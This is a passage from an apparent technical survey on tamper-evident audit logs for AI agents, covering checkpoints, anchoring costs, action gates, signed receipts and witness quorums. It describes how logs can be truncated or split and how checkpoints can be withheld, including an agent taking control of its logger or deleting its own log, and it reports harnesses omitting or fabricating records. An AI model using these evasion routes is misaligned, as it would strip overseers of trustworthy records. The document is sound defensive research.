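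Wu and colleagues tested the checkpoint only as part of the component that protects the agent's memory. When they removed that component, attacks in one family succeeded 96 percent of the time instead of never. But the component also controls which stored information the agent may trust, so the result can't show how much the checkpoints contributed. LoopHarness makes a checkpoint in every round, so the guarantee covers all but at most one round of entries.

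## How many entries remain unprotected, and how can that number be reduced?

A logger that sends checkpoints regularly still leaves its newest entries uncovered for a while. If the log has *n* entries and the last effective checkpoint covers *m* of them, the uncovered tail has

*u* = *n* − *m*

entries. An attacker who deletes some or all of them from the end leaves a log that agrees with every checkpoint. In the eight-entry example, *n* is 8 and *m* is 6, so the uncovered tail is e7 and e8.

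### Counting the tail in entries and seconds

A checkpoint works only if the logger has published it, the holder has kept it and a verifier will compare it with the log. If the logger computes a checkpoint for all eight entries but never sends it off the machine, *m* is still 6. If the holder loses the six-entry checkpoint and the next older one covers three entries, *m* falls to 3. If nobody compares the checkpoint with the log, *m* is zero in practice.

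To convert entries to time, suppose the logger writes *r* entries per second, makes a checkpoint every *T* seconds and needs *d* seconds to get each one to the holder. Just before a new checkpoint takes effect, the previous one describes the log as it stood *T* + *d* seconds ago. If an outage then delays the new checkpoint by another *o* seconds, the tail can grow to

*u* = *r*(*T* + *d* + *o*).

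If an agent logs one event per second, with a checkpoint every 100 seconds and a publication delay of 20 seconds, the unprotected tail varies between 20 and 120 entries. A one-hour outage raises the maximum to 3,720. The busy agent in Sharif's estimate writes about one entry every nine seconds, so the same settings leave at most about 14 entries unprotected normally and about 430 after the outage. The maximum matters more than the average because an attacker may be able to choose when to truncate the log.

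On a blockchain, *d* can be much longer than the time it takes to send a message. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, an anchor's time should be the moment the chain has verifiably included it and, where applicable, finalized it. If that takes ten minutes and the agent logs one event per second, cutting the interval from 100 seconds to 10 reduces the maximum tail only from 700 entries to 610.

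Agents also work in bursts, so a logger that uses only a timer can build up many unprotected entries in a busy minute. A logger that only counts entries can leave the last few unprotected when activity stops. In the example, a logger that makes a checkpoint after every six entries would make one after e6 and the next after e12, but the session ends at e8, so e7 and e8 would stay unprotected. It is safer to make a checkpoint after a set number of entries or seconds, whichever comes first.

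### Late and missing checkpoints

*CATP* notes that the checkpoint interval limits the loss only if publication, retention and checking all succeed. An attacker on the logging machine can stop the program that sends checkpoints, and a dishonest operator can send them late. In either case, the unprotected tail can grow past its intended maximum as the agent keeps working. Bindschaedler and colleagues list outages and deliberate delay among the limits of their system, and point out that detecting delay requires a watcher to monitor how regularly the anchors arrive.

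A late or missing checkpoint should therefore raise an alarm by itself. With checkpoints due every 100 seconds, a watcher might allow 150 seconds between arrivals before alerting someone. The alarm doesn't protect the entries written in that time, but investigators learn when to start looking and have a chance to copy the log before anyone truncates it. The watcher also needs to record the gap, because a verifier who sees only the surviving checkpoints months later can't tell whether the next one was due in ten seconds or was already an hour late.

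A logger may have nothing to send while its agent is idle, so silence doesn't necessarily mean that anchoring has stopped. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The supervisor handles all the agent's network and file operations, logs them and anchors the log in an outside ledger. It also sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, so that anyone reading the ledger can tell whether the agent is idle or anchoring has stopped.

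A heartbeat that includes the current entry count and head is another checkpoint. An attacker who has taken over the logger could keep sending heartbeats with the old count, so regular heartbeats don't prove that the log is up to date.

### Choosing the moment for a checkpoint

A shorter interval reduces the tail at all times, but a logger can also time its checkpoints according to what the agent is doing. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that a high-risk deployment could anchor its log after every privileged action, and a low-risk simulator could do so at the end of each mission. The table applies several such rules to the example, assuming that each checkpoint reaches its holder immediately and the attacker arrives after e8.

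| When the logger makes a checkpoint | Checkpoints in the example | Uncovered entries after e8 |
|---|---|---|
| After every six entries | After e6 | e7 and e8 |
| After each privileged action | After e6 and e7 | e8 |
| At the end of the session | After e8 | None |
| After every entry | After each of e1 to e8 | None |

Checkpoints after privileged actions work well here. The checkpoint after e7 covers the deletion of the customer table and everything that led to it, including the web page in e5, which a list of privileged actions would probably omit. Case B then fails the count check because the log has six entries and the checkpoint recorded seven. The logger sends only two checkpoints, and it would rarely need to send one for an agent that mostly reads files.

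The rule depends on classifying actions correctly. An agent that does harm through many small, permitted steps might never trigger a checkpoint, so the logger also needs a timer.

A checkpoint at the end of the session covers every entry if the session ends normally, but nothing is covered until then. An attacker who arrives between e7 and e8 could delete all seven entries. This rule suits short sessions or work that can do little damage. In a longer job, a checkpoint after each step limits the loss to that step. Wu and colleagues similarly leave at most one round of their agent's work uncovered.

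All these rules leave a gap between the action and its checkpoint. If e7 had given the agent control of the logger instead of deleting a table, the agent could have stopped the checkpoint from being sent. To close this gap, the logger has to send the checkpoint before the action runs.

### What frequent anchoring costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost of anchoring 100,000 events on a public blockchain, with one anchor per batch. They compare Ethereum with a layer-2 chain, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in groups.

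| Events per batch | Time to fill a batch at one event per second | Anchors | Cost on a layer-2 chain | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | 100 | $0.23 | $688.50 |

These are projections from one measurement and several assumed prices. Blockchains measure the work in a transaction in units called gas. The researchers sent 100 anchors to a test network and found that each used 91,800 gas on average. They then assumed a gas price of 30 gwei on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on the layer-2 chain, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether, and a price of $2,500 per ether. One anchor on Ethereum therefore costs

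91,800 × 30 × 10⁻⁹ × $2,500 ≈ $6.89,

and one on the layer-2 chain costs about a quarter of a cent. The 3,000-fold difference between the two is just the ratio of the assumed gas prices. Bindschaedler and colleagues call the dollar figures illustrative because gas prices fluctuate.

The total cost depends on the number of anchors, so making batches one-tenth the size makes anchoring ten times as expensive. The busy agent in Sharif's estimate produces 100,000 events in ten days. Anchoring them in batches of 100 would cost about $0.23 a day on the layer-2 chain or $689 a day on Ethereum. Anchoring every entry separately would cost almost $69,000 a day on Ethereum but about $23 on the layer-2 chain, which a company might accept for an agent with access to customer data.

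Anchoring on a timer adds to the cost, because the logger writes anchors even when the agent is idle. One anchor every 100 seconds is 864 a day, which cost about $2 on the layer-2 chain or $5,900 on Ethereum.

The times in the table exclude publication delay. If an anchor took one minute to become final, a ten-event batch would leave up to 70 entries unprotected at one event per second, rather than ten. The calculation also assumes a steady event rate, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that real agents produce events in bursts, which would change the times.

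Anchoring adds little work for the logger. Building and signing an anchor takes roughly 26 milliseconds, once per batch, and the logger can submit the anchor while the agent continues. The median time to record an event was about 48 microseconds with or without anchoring.

### Waiting for an acknowledgement before acting

The strictest way to protect a dangerous action is to hold it until an outside party confirms that it has a checkpoint covering the request. A gate, meaning a component that can block the agent's actions, would do the following:

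1. The logger writes an entry with the action that the agent proposes.
2. It sends the holder a checkpoint that covers this entry.
3. The holder stores the checkpoint and returns a signed acknowledgement.
4. The gate checks the acknowledgement and lets the action go ahead.
5. The logger writes another entry with the result.

In the example, the holder would have a checkpoint covering the request to delete the customer table before the table was deleted. An attacker could still remove the entry recording the result, but removing the request would make the log fail verification. Without the result entry, the log would not show whether the table was deleted, but investigators can usually check that in the database.

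The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* applies a local form of this rule. If it can't add an authorization record to its log, it doesn't run the operation. If it can't add the final record, it reports an audit failure, since it can't undo the operation. But a successful local write doesn't put a checkpoint outside the machine. Forcing each record to disk before acting is also optional. With that option off, as it was in the paper's measurements, a crash could lose an authorization record after the operation had run.

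Some ordinary logging systems have long waited for each record to be written before proceeding. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes systems that send each event, as it occurs, to storage that doesn't allow rewriting. This closes the gap between an event and its protected record. The main drawback is that the waiting slows a busy computer considerably.

An agent acts much less often, so the delay depends mostly on the holder. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and waited 100 milliseconds for a server's reply each time, it would spend about 17 minutes a day waiting. If it waited one minute for a blockchain each time, a day's actions would require almost seven days of waiting. Waiting for a blockchain could still be practical for an agent that takes only a few privileged actions a day.

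*Airlock*, by Abdollahi and colleagues, makes only some actions wait. It opens a new HTTPS connection, the usual encrypted connection to a web service, only after anchoring its record outside. File operations go ahead immediately, and the system anchors activity in two-second windows. This is a sensible compromise, because agents touch files constantly and data sent to an outside service can't be taken back. However, an agent already connected to the database could delete the table without opening a new connection.

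*Airlock* states that earlier log entries remain intact if an attacker takes over the supervisor. This claim is slightly too strong for file operations, because the latest entries may not have reached the ledger yet. A more careful statement in the same paper covers only records the supervisor has already anchored.

The operator also has to decide what the agent should do when the holder is unreachable. If the agent stops, no action goes uncovered, but anyone who can block the connection can halt the agent. *AuthGuard-R* treats keeping a robot stopped as an attack, and an agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave things worse than if it had finished. If the agent proceeds, an attacker can make the uncovered tail as long as they like by keeping the connection blocked. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose to proceed, so in their system the tail grows until the connection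 returns.

A gate can also set a limit between these extremes. It stores the latest acknowledged count, *m*, and blocks any action that would bring *n* − *m* above a chosen number, *K*. Unlike an interval, this limits the length of the tail, because an outage stops the agent instead of extending the tail. With *K* set to 100, an agent that logs one event per second could work for at most 100 seconds without an acknowledgement, and the busy agent in Sharif's estimate could work for about 14 minutes. The gate can still make irreversible actions wait for an acknowledgement and use the allowance only for routine ones. An attacker who takes over the logger could delete at most *K* entries from before the takeover without contradicting a checkpoint. The gate has to be outside the agent's control, or the agent could raise *K*.

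### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Another party's records can reveal an entry that no checkpoint covers. In case B, for example, the database may have recorded the deletion. An operator who controls both the agent and the database could alter both records, so the evidence is stronger when the service belongs to someone else and signs its records.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello for such receipts. The agent presents an authorization token, a signed credential that also contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner. When the agent calls a service, the service does the following:

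1. It checks the token's signature and carries out or refuses the request.
2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it.
4. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own key and submits it to a public append-only log.

The owner can later find the receipts by searching the public log for the token's hash, then check the signatures and decrypt the contents. The agent and its operator can't forge a receipt because they don't have the service's key. They also can't redirect receipts to someone else, because the encryption key is in the signed token.

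Each receipt is 467 bytes, so 10,000 a day come to under 5 megabytes. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a service needed a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and an owner needed 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times don't include reaching a real one. Figuera recommends that services submit receipts in the background, so a receipt may appear some time after the action.

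In the example, a receipt from the database for e7 would expose the truncated log, as a *CATP* receipt would. Unlike a *CATP* receipt, it would exist even if the logger had never written e7. If the agent calls no service, however, no receipts exist, and the owner can't tell an agent that did nothing from one that acted without using the network. For example, an agent that deletes files on its own machine, perhaps including its log, leaves no receipt of the deletion. Figuera suggests that selected services could send regular heartbeats during a session, so missing heartbeats would be evidence of suppression. The protocol doesn't include this yet, and Figuera notes that the operator could block the heartbeats too.

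A service that colludes with the operator can issue false receipts, and the protocol assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. The public log might return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would verify. An owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services submit receipts to several independent logs. The owner also needs to know every token the agent used. If the wider access granted in e6 came with a new token, a search for the old token would miss the receipt for e7.

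The largest practical obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Until that changes, investigators mostly have to rely on services' ordinary logs, which may be unsigned and available only on request.

When a system issues no receipts, a verifier can compare its state before and after a run. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines a test that matches every observed change to a record of an approved and completed action, and every such record to an observed change. An unrecorded change suggests that the agent bypassed its approval step or that an entry is missing, while a record with no matching change suggests a false entry. In case B, the customer table exists before the run but not after it, and the surviving log has no entry for deleting it.

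This catches local changes that receipts miss, but it doesn't detect actions that only read data or unlogged changes that the agent reverses before the second snapshot. In the paper's definition, the agent's own runtime reports the changes, so a verifier who distrusts the runtime needs someone else to take the two snapshots.

### Actions that never reached the log

Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries a log contains, while completeness means that the log contains every action it should. Checkpoints help only with integrity, because an unlogged action doesn't change them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a verifier who has only an agent's log and its checkpoints can't confirm that every email the agent sent had approval. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email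 without approval and never logs it. The log and checkpoints are identical in both, so the verifier must reach the same conclusion, and the conclusion that every email had approval would be wrong in the second.

If an attacker deletes an entry written after the last checkpoint, a verifier with only the log and its checkpoints can't tell whether the entry was deleted or the action was never recorded. More frequent checkpoints reduce the number of entries an attacker can delete undetected, but they don't help with actions that never reached the logger.

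The proof assumes that the extra action leaves every independent record unchanged. It doesn't apply if, for example, all external email has to pass through a gateway that another team runs. A single email that appears in the gateway's log but not in a complete list of approvals disproves the claim. Confirming the claim is harder, because the verifier needs evidence that no email could have bypassed the gateway.

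In a constructed case in the paper, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes verification and lists three external emails, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The verifier knows that the two records disagree but not why. Perhaps the agent bypassed its logger when it sent the fourth email, perhaps an entry has disappeared from the log, or perhaps a person was using the agent's account. If the clocks are accurate and the missing email falls between two surviving entries, truncation alone can't explain it, because truncation would have removed the later entry as well.

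Entries can also go missing without an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its log lost 10 percent of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, 22 percent with four and 31 percent with eight. Making each process lock the file and force its record to disk stopped the losses in the tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A checkpoint made before this fix would still have matched the damaged log, because the checkpoint would never have included the missing records.

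*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* supports its argument with the experiment on 28 omissions and fabrications that Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Hearsay*. They made aider, a coding harness, write false records while it kept a hash chain over them. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain was bound to pass verification every time, because aider computed the hashes after introducing the errors.

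The outside ledger that exposed all 28 recorded every message between the harness and the model, as well as the programs that ran and the files that changed. Checking the ledger against the audit trail revealed the 14 missing replies, and checking the trail against the ledger revealed the 14 invented sentences. Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting the records, and the method found 64 of 66 alterations. It also found a real fault in the unaltered records, where SWE-agent, another coding harness, had left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. The harness had rejected these calls, so the missing entries were requests that were never carried out.

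These results come from five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes. They also depend on the outside ledger's operator being honest, although for one set of runs the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. The ledger is a hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest row, so any rows added since the last timestamp are also uncovered.

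## Who can be trusted to hold the checkpoints?

A checkpoint reveals a cut only if whoever cut the log couldn't also delete or replace the checkpoint, so the right holder depends on who the suspect is. Keeping the checkpoint in a file under another user account may be enough against an agent that can write only to its own log, but an administrator can usually change both the log and the file. The table lists holders roughly from weakest to strongest, assuming the operator is the suspect.

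| Holder | Who could delete or replace the checkpoint | Who can check it | If the holder is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same database | Anyone who can write to the database, though a MAC prevents forgery | Whoever has the MAC key | Logging has usually stopped too |
| Another file or account on the same host | The host's administrator | Whoever the administrator lets in | The whole host has probably failed |
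| Write-once storage | The owner of the storage | Whoever the owner lets in | New entries stay uncovered |
| A separate organization | That organization | Anyone it answers | New entries stay uncovered |
| A timestamping authority | Whoever keeps its timestamps, often the operator | Anyone who trusts the authority's certificate | New entries get later timestamps or none |
| A log with witnesses | The log's operator, with enough dishonest witnesses | Anyone with the right public keys | The other witnesses may be enough |
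| A public blockchain | Nobody, once the anchor is final and while the chain survives | Anyone who can read the chain | New entries stay uncovered |

### nr-vault and its two anchors

nr-vault stores secrets for websites built with TYPO3, a content management system, and logs each access in a hash-chained database table. It has nothing to do with AI agents, but the log has the same structure as theirs. TYPO3's *ADR-034* (2026), a design record from 30 July, explains how the extension's developers discovered that they had missed truncation.

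The old verifier checked the links between rows, recomputed each row's hash and looked for gaps in the row numbers. The table still passed all these checks after a single database command deleted every row numbered above 4,711. It also passed when it was completely empty.

The developers fixed this by recording, in another table of the same database, that row *A* exists and has the hash *H*. They authenticate the record with a MAC whose key is derived from a master key kept outside the database. An intruder who can only write to the database can therefore delete the record but can't forge a new one.

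An earlier attempt stored the number of rows instead. If someone used the website while the verifier was running, the log grew and the verifier falsely reported a truncation. The current record avoids these false alarms because new entries can't make an existing row disappear.

The record needs the hash as well as the row number. Suppose it names row 8 in the eight-entry example, and an intruder deletes rows 5 to 8. Two of the three database systems that nr-vault supports may then reuse those numbers, one immediately and the other after a restart. After four ordinary new entries, row 8 would exist again, but with a different hash.

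The verifier reports one of four main statuses:

| Status | What the verifier found | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ok | The row exists and its hash matches | No cut below that row, or a rollback of the whole database |
| VIOLATED | The row is missing or has a different hash | Truncation or tail replacement |
| UNREADABLE | The record is malformed or its MAC is wrong | Tampering, or a new master key without a new record |
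| NOT ARMED | There is no record | A new installation, or someone deleted the record |

NOT ARMED is the hardest status to interpret, because a new installation and a deleted record look the same in the database. By default, nr-vault only warns and then creates a new record at the next logged event. An intruder could delete the record, truncate the log and wait for somebody to use the website. The new record would match the shortened log, and the status would return to ok. TYPO3 considers this worse than having no record.

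An optional setting prevents this by treating a missing record as a critical error and refusing to create one automatically. The setting is in a configuration file, so someone who can only write to the database can't change it, but a website administrator can switch it off. The developers first tried to make an exception for logs that looked new. They dropped it because an intruder could make an old log look new by deleting every entry.

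nr-vault also moves the record forward only while what it states is still true, so later entries cannot clear a violation. If the record moved with every new entry, an intruder could truncate the log and wait for it to grow past the old row number. Changing the master key requires a new MAC, so nr-vault first checks that the old row still exists. An earlier version skipped that check because it tried to read the old record with the new key.

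Two attacks still produce the status ok. An intruder can save a copy of the record, later cut the log back to the point where the copy was made, and restore the copy, whose MAC is still valid. An intruder can also restore the whole database from an earlier copy, which takes the log and the record back together. The design record lists both as accepted limits, and detecting these attacks depends on evidence held outside the database.

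nr-vault therefore has a separate external anchor, which TYPO3's *Audit evidence*, the extension's guide to its log, describes. It can send the latest row number and hash to the system's logging service, a file or a web address. The verifier then checks that the log still reaches the anchored row and that the row's hash hasn't changed. It uses the anchor with the highest row number, even if a lower one arrived later.

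The file option keeps anchors on the same host as the log, which is only slightly better than keeping them in the database. It protects against someone who has only database access, but an intruder who controls the host can truncate the anchor file along with the log. TYPO3 recommends sending anchors to another machine. Anchors in the guide's sample have no signature or MAC, so anyone who can write to the receiving machine could add a fake anchor with a very high row number and trigger a false alarm.

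If a delivery fails, nr-vault raises an alert but lets the website continue, so entries from the outage have no independent copy. This makes sense for a website that needs its passwords to work, but an agent about to delete customer data could reasonably wait.

### Write-once storage, outside organizations and timestamps

Write-once storage accepts new data and refuses changes, often until a retention period ends, so an agent or intruder on the logging machine can't remove a checkpoint. The storage's owner can still destroy the device, close the account or delete the checkpoint once the period ends. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits, which makes sense if a team other than the logger's administrators controls the storage. This setup provides weaker evidence for a regulator who suspects the company itself.

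Giving the checkpoint to a separate organization takes it out of the operator's control. In a dispute between two companies, each could hold the other's checkpoints. Company A has good reason to keep evidence that company B's log once had six entries, and if B signed the checkpoint, A can't have invented it. A supplier that depends on the operator's business is a riskier choice, because it might delete a checkpoint if the operator asked, and nobody else would have a copy.

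Timestamping authorities offer less protection against truncation than they seem to. An authority receives a hash and returns a token, a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. The operator normally keeps the token and can delete it together with the end of the log. The authority also does not know which hashes belong to the same log. After the cut in case A, the operator could get a genuine new token for h4, but it would show only that the four remaining entries existed by then.

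Tokens do prevent backdating. In case C, the operator can't get an honest authority to certify that h8′ existed before the operator wrote the false entries. Some authorities also chain their tokens together and publish a recent hash somewhere widely read, such as a newspaper, so that even the authority can't insert a false token later. But tokens reveal truncation only if someone other than the operator keeps them.

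### Split views

An operator can show different versions of a log to different parties, which is called a split view. Suppose the operator in the example shows all eight entries to the database's owner and only the first four to a regulator. Both versions pass verification, and the operator can sign a checkpoint for each. Neither the owner nor the regulator will notice unless they compare what they received.

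A truncated version is particularly easy to use in a split view because it is an earlier state of the real log. The operator may have signed the four-entry checkpoint honestly when the log had four entries, and can present it again later.

Witnesses are meant to compare checkpoints on everyone's behalf. An IETF (2026) draft on checkpointed logs defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that checks each checkpoint against the earlier ones, then keeps or countersigns it. The countersignature, or cosignature, accompanies the checkpoint, so a verifier who trusts the witness can check the cosignature without contacting anyone.

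### What a witness checks

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* is an open specification for this exchange. The log sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that the witness cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness does the following:

1. It checks that it knows the log and that the log's signature is valid.
2. It refuses if the new checkpoint has fewer entries than the stated old size.
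3. It compares the stated old size with the one it remembers. If they differ, it refuses and returns the size it remembers.
4. If the new and old sizes are equal, it requires identical roots. If the log has grown, it requires a valid consistency proof.
5. It saves the new checkpoint and then returns a cosignature with the time.

Suppose the witness has cosigned the six-entry checkpoint from the example. In case A, the operator can't get a cosignature for a four-entry checkpoint. If the operator truthfully gives the old size as six, the request fails at step 2, and if it falsely gives four, the request fails at step 3. In case C, the false log has eight entries, but no valid proof connects it to the original six, so the request fails at step 4. Case B passes because the log still contains the six entries that the cosigned checkpoint covers.

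The witness has to do steps 3 and 5 as one uninterrupted operation. Suppose its saved checkpoint covers four entries, and it receives two requests at the same moment, one for a checkpoint of six entries and one for a checkpoint of eight. If it checks both against the saved checkpoint, saves the one with eight entries and then saves the one with six, it no longer has a record of the last two entries. The operator could then replace them and get a cosignature for the false version. The specification describes this race and forbids it.

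A witness needs very little storage because it has to store only the latest checkpoint for each log. Like any holder of checkpoints, it does not see the log entries, though the log sizes in the checkpoints reveal how busy the agent is. The specification also recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers, which is useful for evidence that may have to last many years.

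### How many witnesses must collude

A single witness could sign two conflicting histories, by mistake or for a bribe. Verifiers can therefore require cosignatures from several witnesses. The companion specification, *tlog cosignature*, recommends checking a quorum to prevent split views.

Let *n* be the number of witnesses that the verifiers accept and *k* the number of cosignatures they require. To maintain two histories, the operator needs *k* current cosignatures on each, or 2*k* in total. An honest witness follows only one history, so the number of witnesses that must sign both is at least

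2*k* − *n*.

This minimum applies to an operator who showed different histories to different honest witnesses from the start. Deciding to truncate the log only after an incident makes the task harder. If every witness has already cosigned the six-entry checkpoint, no honest witness will give a new cosignature to a four-entry one, so all *k* signers must be dishonest.

| Witnesses, *n* | Cosignatures required, *k* | Dishonest witnesses needed for a planned split | Dishonest witnesses needed after all have signed | Witnesses that can be offline |
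|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Requiring three cosignatures out of five protects against a planned split no better than a single witness does, because the operator needs only one dishonest witness. That witness signs both versions, and the operator sends each version to two of the four honest witnesses. Requiring two out of five is worse, because the operator can get each version signed by a different pair of honest witnesses. Requiring four out of five protects much better, but then two simultaneous outages stop new checkpoints.

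The calculation also assumes that all verifiers use the same list of witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that develops public signature logs, describes how a log can exploit differences between lists. If a client trusts entirely different witnesses from a monitor, which watches the whole log, the log can show each group of witnesses its own tree without anyone noticing, even if all the witnesses are honest. Companies that want to settle disputes with witnessed logs therefore have to agree on the witnesses as well as the log.

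Under a plan on the Sigsum list, a slow witness doesn't hold up the others. The log contacts all its witnesses at once and publishes the checkpoint as soon as enough have signed. If a witness hasn't answered by the next checkpoint, the log leaves it out for a round or more. When the log tries that witness again, the log may send the wrong old size, and the witness then refuses to sign and returns the correct one. Witnesses that were left out still have a shorter history on record, so the number of dishonest witnesses needed for truncation can fall from *k* towards 2*k* − *n*.

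### Old checkpoints with valid cosignatures

A witness refuses to sign a shorter log, but it can't withdraw an old signature. If it cosigned the example log at four entries and again at six, the operator can give a regulator the four-entry checkpoint with its original cosignature, and everything will verify.

Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes this attack on public logs. The log keeps returning the same old checkpoint to a monitor, or lets the monitor advance very slowly, while other users accept entries from newer checkpoints. Neither the log nor the witnesses have signed anything inconsistent, so there is no misbehaviour to prove afterwards. The notes suggest adding a timestamp to each checkpoint and having witnesses check that it is roughly correct, so that the monitor can demand a recent checkpoint.

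Cosignatures now include such a time. A post on the Sigsum list interprets one as three claims by the witness:

- it has seen this tree from this log;
- at the stated time, this was the newest tree it had seen from the log;
- the tree includes every entry from the log that the witness has ever cosigned.

The last claim rules out truncation below any size the witness had cosigned by then. A verifier can check whether that time is late enough for its purpose. It might require a cosignature from the past day for a running agent, but for an old incident it makes more sense to ask for one made after the incident.

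A recent timestamp on a cosignature can also give false reassurance. In case B, the operator can delete e7 and e8, then resubmit the six-entry checkpoint. Because the witness never received a checkpoint covering the deleted entries, the size and root will match those it has stored, and it will return a cosignature with today's date.

It is easy to forget to check that a checkpoint is recent. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes how Valsorda added a public log to a service that distributes encryption keys. Valsorda later noted that the original code let the server hide entries from monitors by giving them an old checkpoint, and fixed this with about 15 lines of code that check the time on the witnesses' cosignatures. The server also publishes a checkpoint once a day when nothing has changed, so a log with no new entries still has a recent checkpoint.

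A suspicious verifier could also ask a witness. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* lets a client submit any validly signed checkpoint with an old size of zero, and a witness that has already cosigned the log replies with the latest size it has recorded. A witness sent the regulator's four-entry checkpoint would therefore reply "6". The reply isn't signed, so it is more useful as a lead than as evidence. The protocol is intended mainly for logs to use, and a proper way for monitors to retrieve checkpoints is still under discussion.

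An operator can instead submit checkpoints as entries in a public log that someone else runs. The public log has its own witnesses, which protect its history. But a search of the log may omit entries, as with the receipts that Figuera proposes. A verifier who searches for an agent's checkpoints could receive the one for four entries but not the one for six. One proposed remedy is a signed statement that the results are complete up to a certain log size.

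A public log provides useful timestamps. Figuera's protocol checks whether the signer's key was still valid when the log recorded a receipt, rather than at the time the signer wrote in it. The same rule would help with checkpoints, because an attacker who steals a logger's key today could write last month's date on a false checkpoint but couldn't make an honest log show that it was recorded then.

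### Witnesses in operation

Several organizations run witnesses, but the ones described here are mostly for testing. Transparency.dev lists two run by Google's TrustFabric team, which warns users not to rely on the development witness for anything. The team intends to keep the staging witness stable but provides it on a best-effort basis. It is still preparing a production version.

IPng Networks offers a testing witness and a staging witness as a courtesy, and its *Certificate Transparency* page says it will support the testing witness until December 2029. In *The Navigli Staging Witness*, Geomys warns that its witness has decent odds of encountering bugs. Geomys monitors the service, but an outage doesn't page anyone. An operator could use these services to try out witnessing today, but a test service subject to I/O failures and resets is a poor basis for evidence in court.

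The number of independent people matters more than the number of machines. The ArmoredWitness network runs the witness software on dedicated hardware devices, and Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* acknowledges that the team behind the network is a single "reputational unit". If that team were dishonest or made a bad update, every device could fail together, so the whole network should count as one witness in the formula above. Likewise, Valsorda's keyserver runs under Geomys's domain, so its users shouldn't treat a Geomys witness as an independent check on it.

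Witnesses could also run out of capacity if every agent had its own log. IPng's testing witness accepts ten requests per second, so 1,000 agent logs that each sent a checkpoint every 100 seconds would use all of its capacity. A company with many agents could combine their entries, or their checkpoints, into one log and have witnesses cosign that.

### A witness for messages between agents

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) includes a witness in a design for agents that work for different organizations. In the paper's example, a doctor's agent refers a patient to a specialist, another agent orders a scan, the laboratory's agent returns the result, and the last message is a claim to an insurer for the cost. For each message, the system saves a bundle with the sender's signature, proof that the message is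 in a log, the log's signed checkpoint and, if the agreed policy requires it, the witness's cosignature. A reviewer can check the bundle later without contacting any of the organizations.

These bundles could help expose truncation. If the insurer keeps a bundle with a checkpoint for six entries, the log's operator can't later claim that the log had only four.

The prototype, however, doesn't have an independent witness. The log and the witness use different keys, but the same process signs with both, under the same administrator. The prototype also omits the consistency check that the design requires the witness to make before signing, so an operator could get cosignatures on two conflicting histories. Alshammari and Bahsi acknowledge all this, treat the witness's independence as an assumption about future deployments, and don't claim protection against collusion between the log and the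 witness.

The reviewer's software partly compensates by checking that one checkpoint extends another, but only for checkpoints that the reviewer has. It also checks a journal of cosigned checkpoints, which is itself a hash chain, and looks for one particular checkpoint in it. The software has no expected length to compare the journal against, so someone could cut off everything after that checkpoint and the journal would still pass.

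The prototype rejected all 17 faulty bundles in its main rejection tests, so it detects invalid or missing evidence of the kinds tested. The tests didn't measure how well witnesses would prevent split views, because the code for that check doesn't exist yet.

### Public blockchains

A public blockchain can hold checkpoints for parties who don't trust any particular company or authority. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the logger sends each batch's root to a contract, a small program on the blockchain. The contract stores the root with the batch number, the time and the sender's address. Once the blockchain has finalized this record, called an anchor, the operator can't remove it. A verifier with an up-to-date copy of the chain can also look up the latest anchor from that address, so the operator can't pass off an old one as current.

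Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five options:

| Option | What the verifier has to trust | What the parties must agree on first | Who can verify | Survives the operator's failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | Not applicable | The operator | No |
| Signed digest | The signing key | The signer's key system | Anyone with the public key | If the operator delivered it |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | The log | Anyone with the proof | If others have copies |
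| Timestamping authority | The authority | The authority | Anyone with the certificate | If others have copies |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Nothing | Anyone with the proof | The anchor survives |

They rate their own design here, and their experiments compare the full system only with versions of itself that lack one or more layers. They call blockchain anchoring the only evaluated configuration that allows neutral verification, which is true partly because they evaluated no other kind of anchor. They acknowledge that the system still needs to be compared with deployed alternatives.

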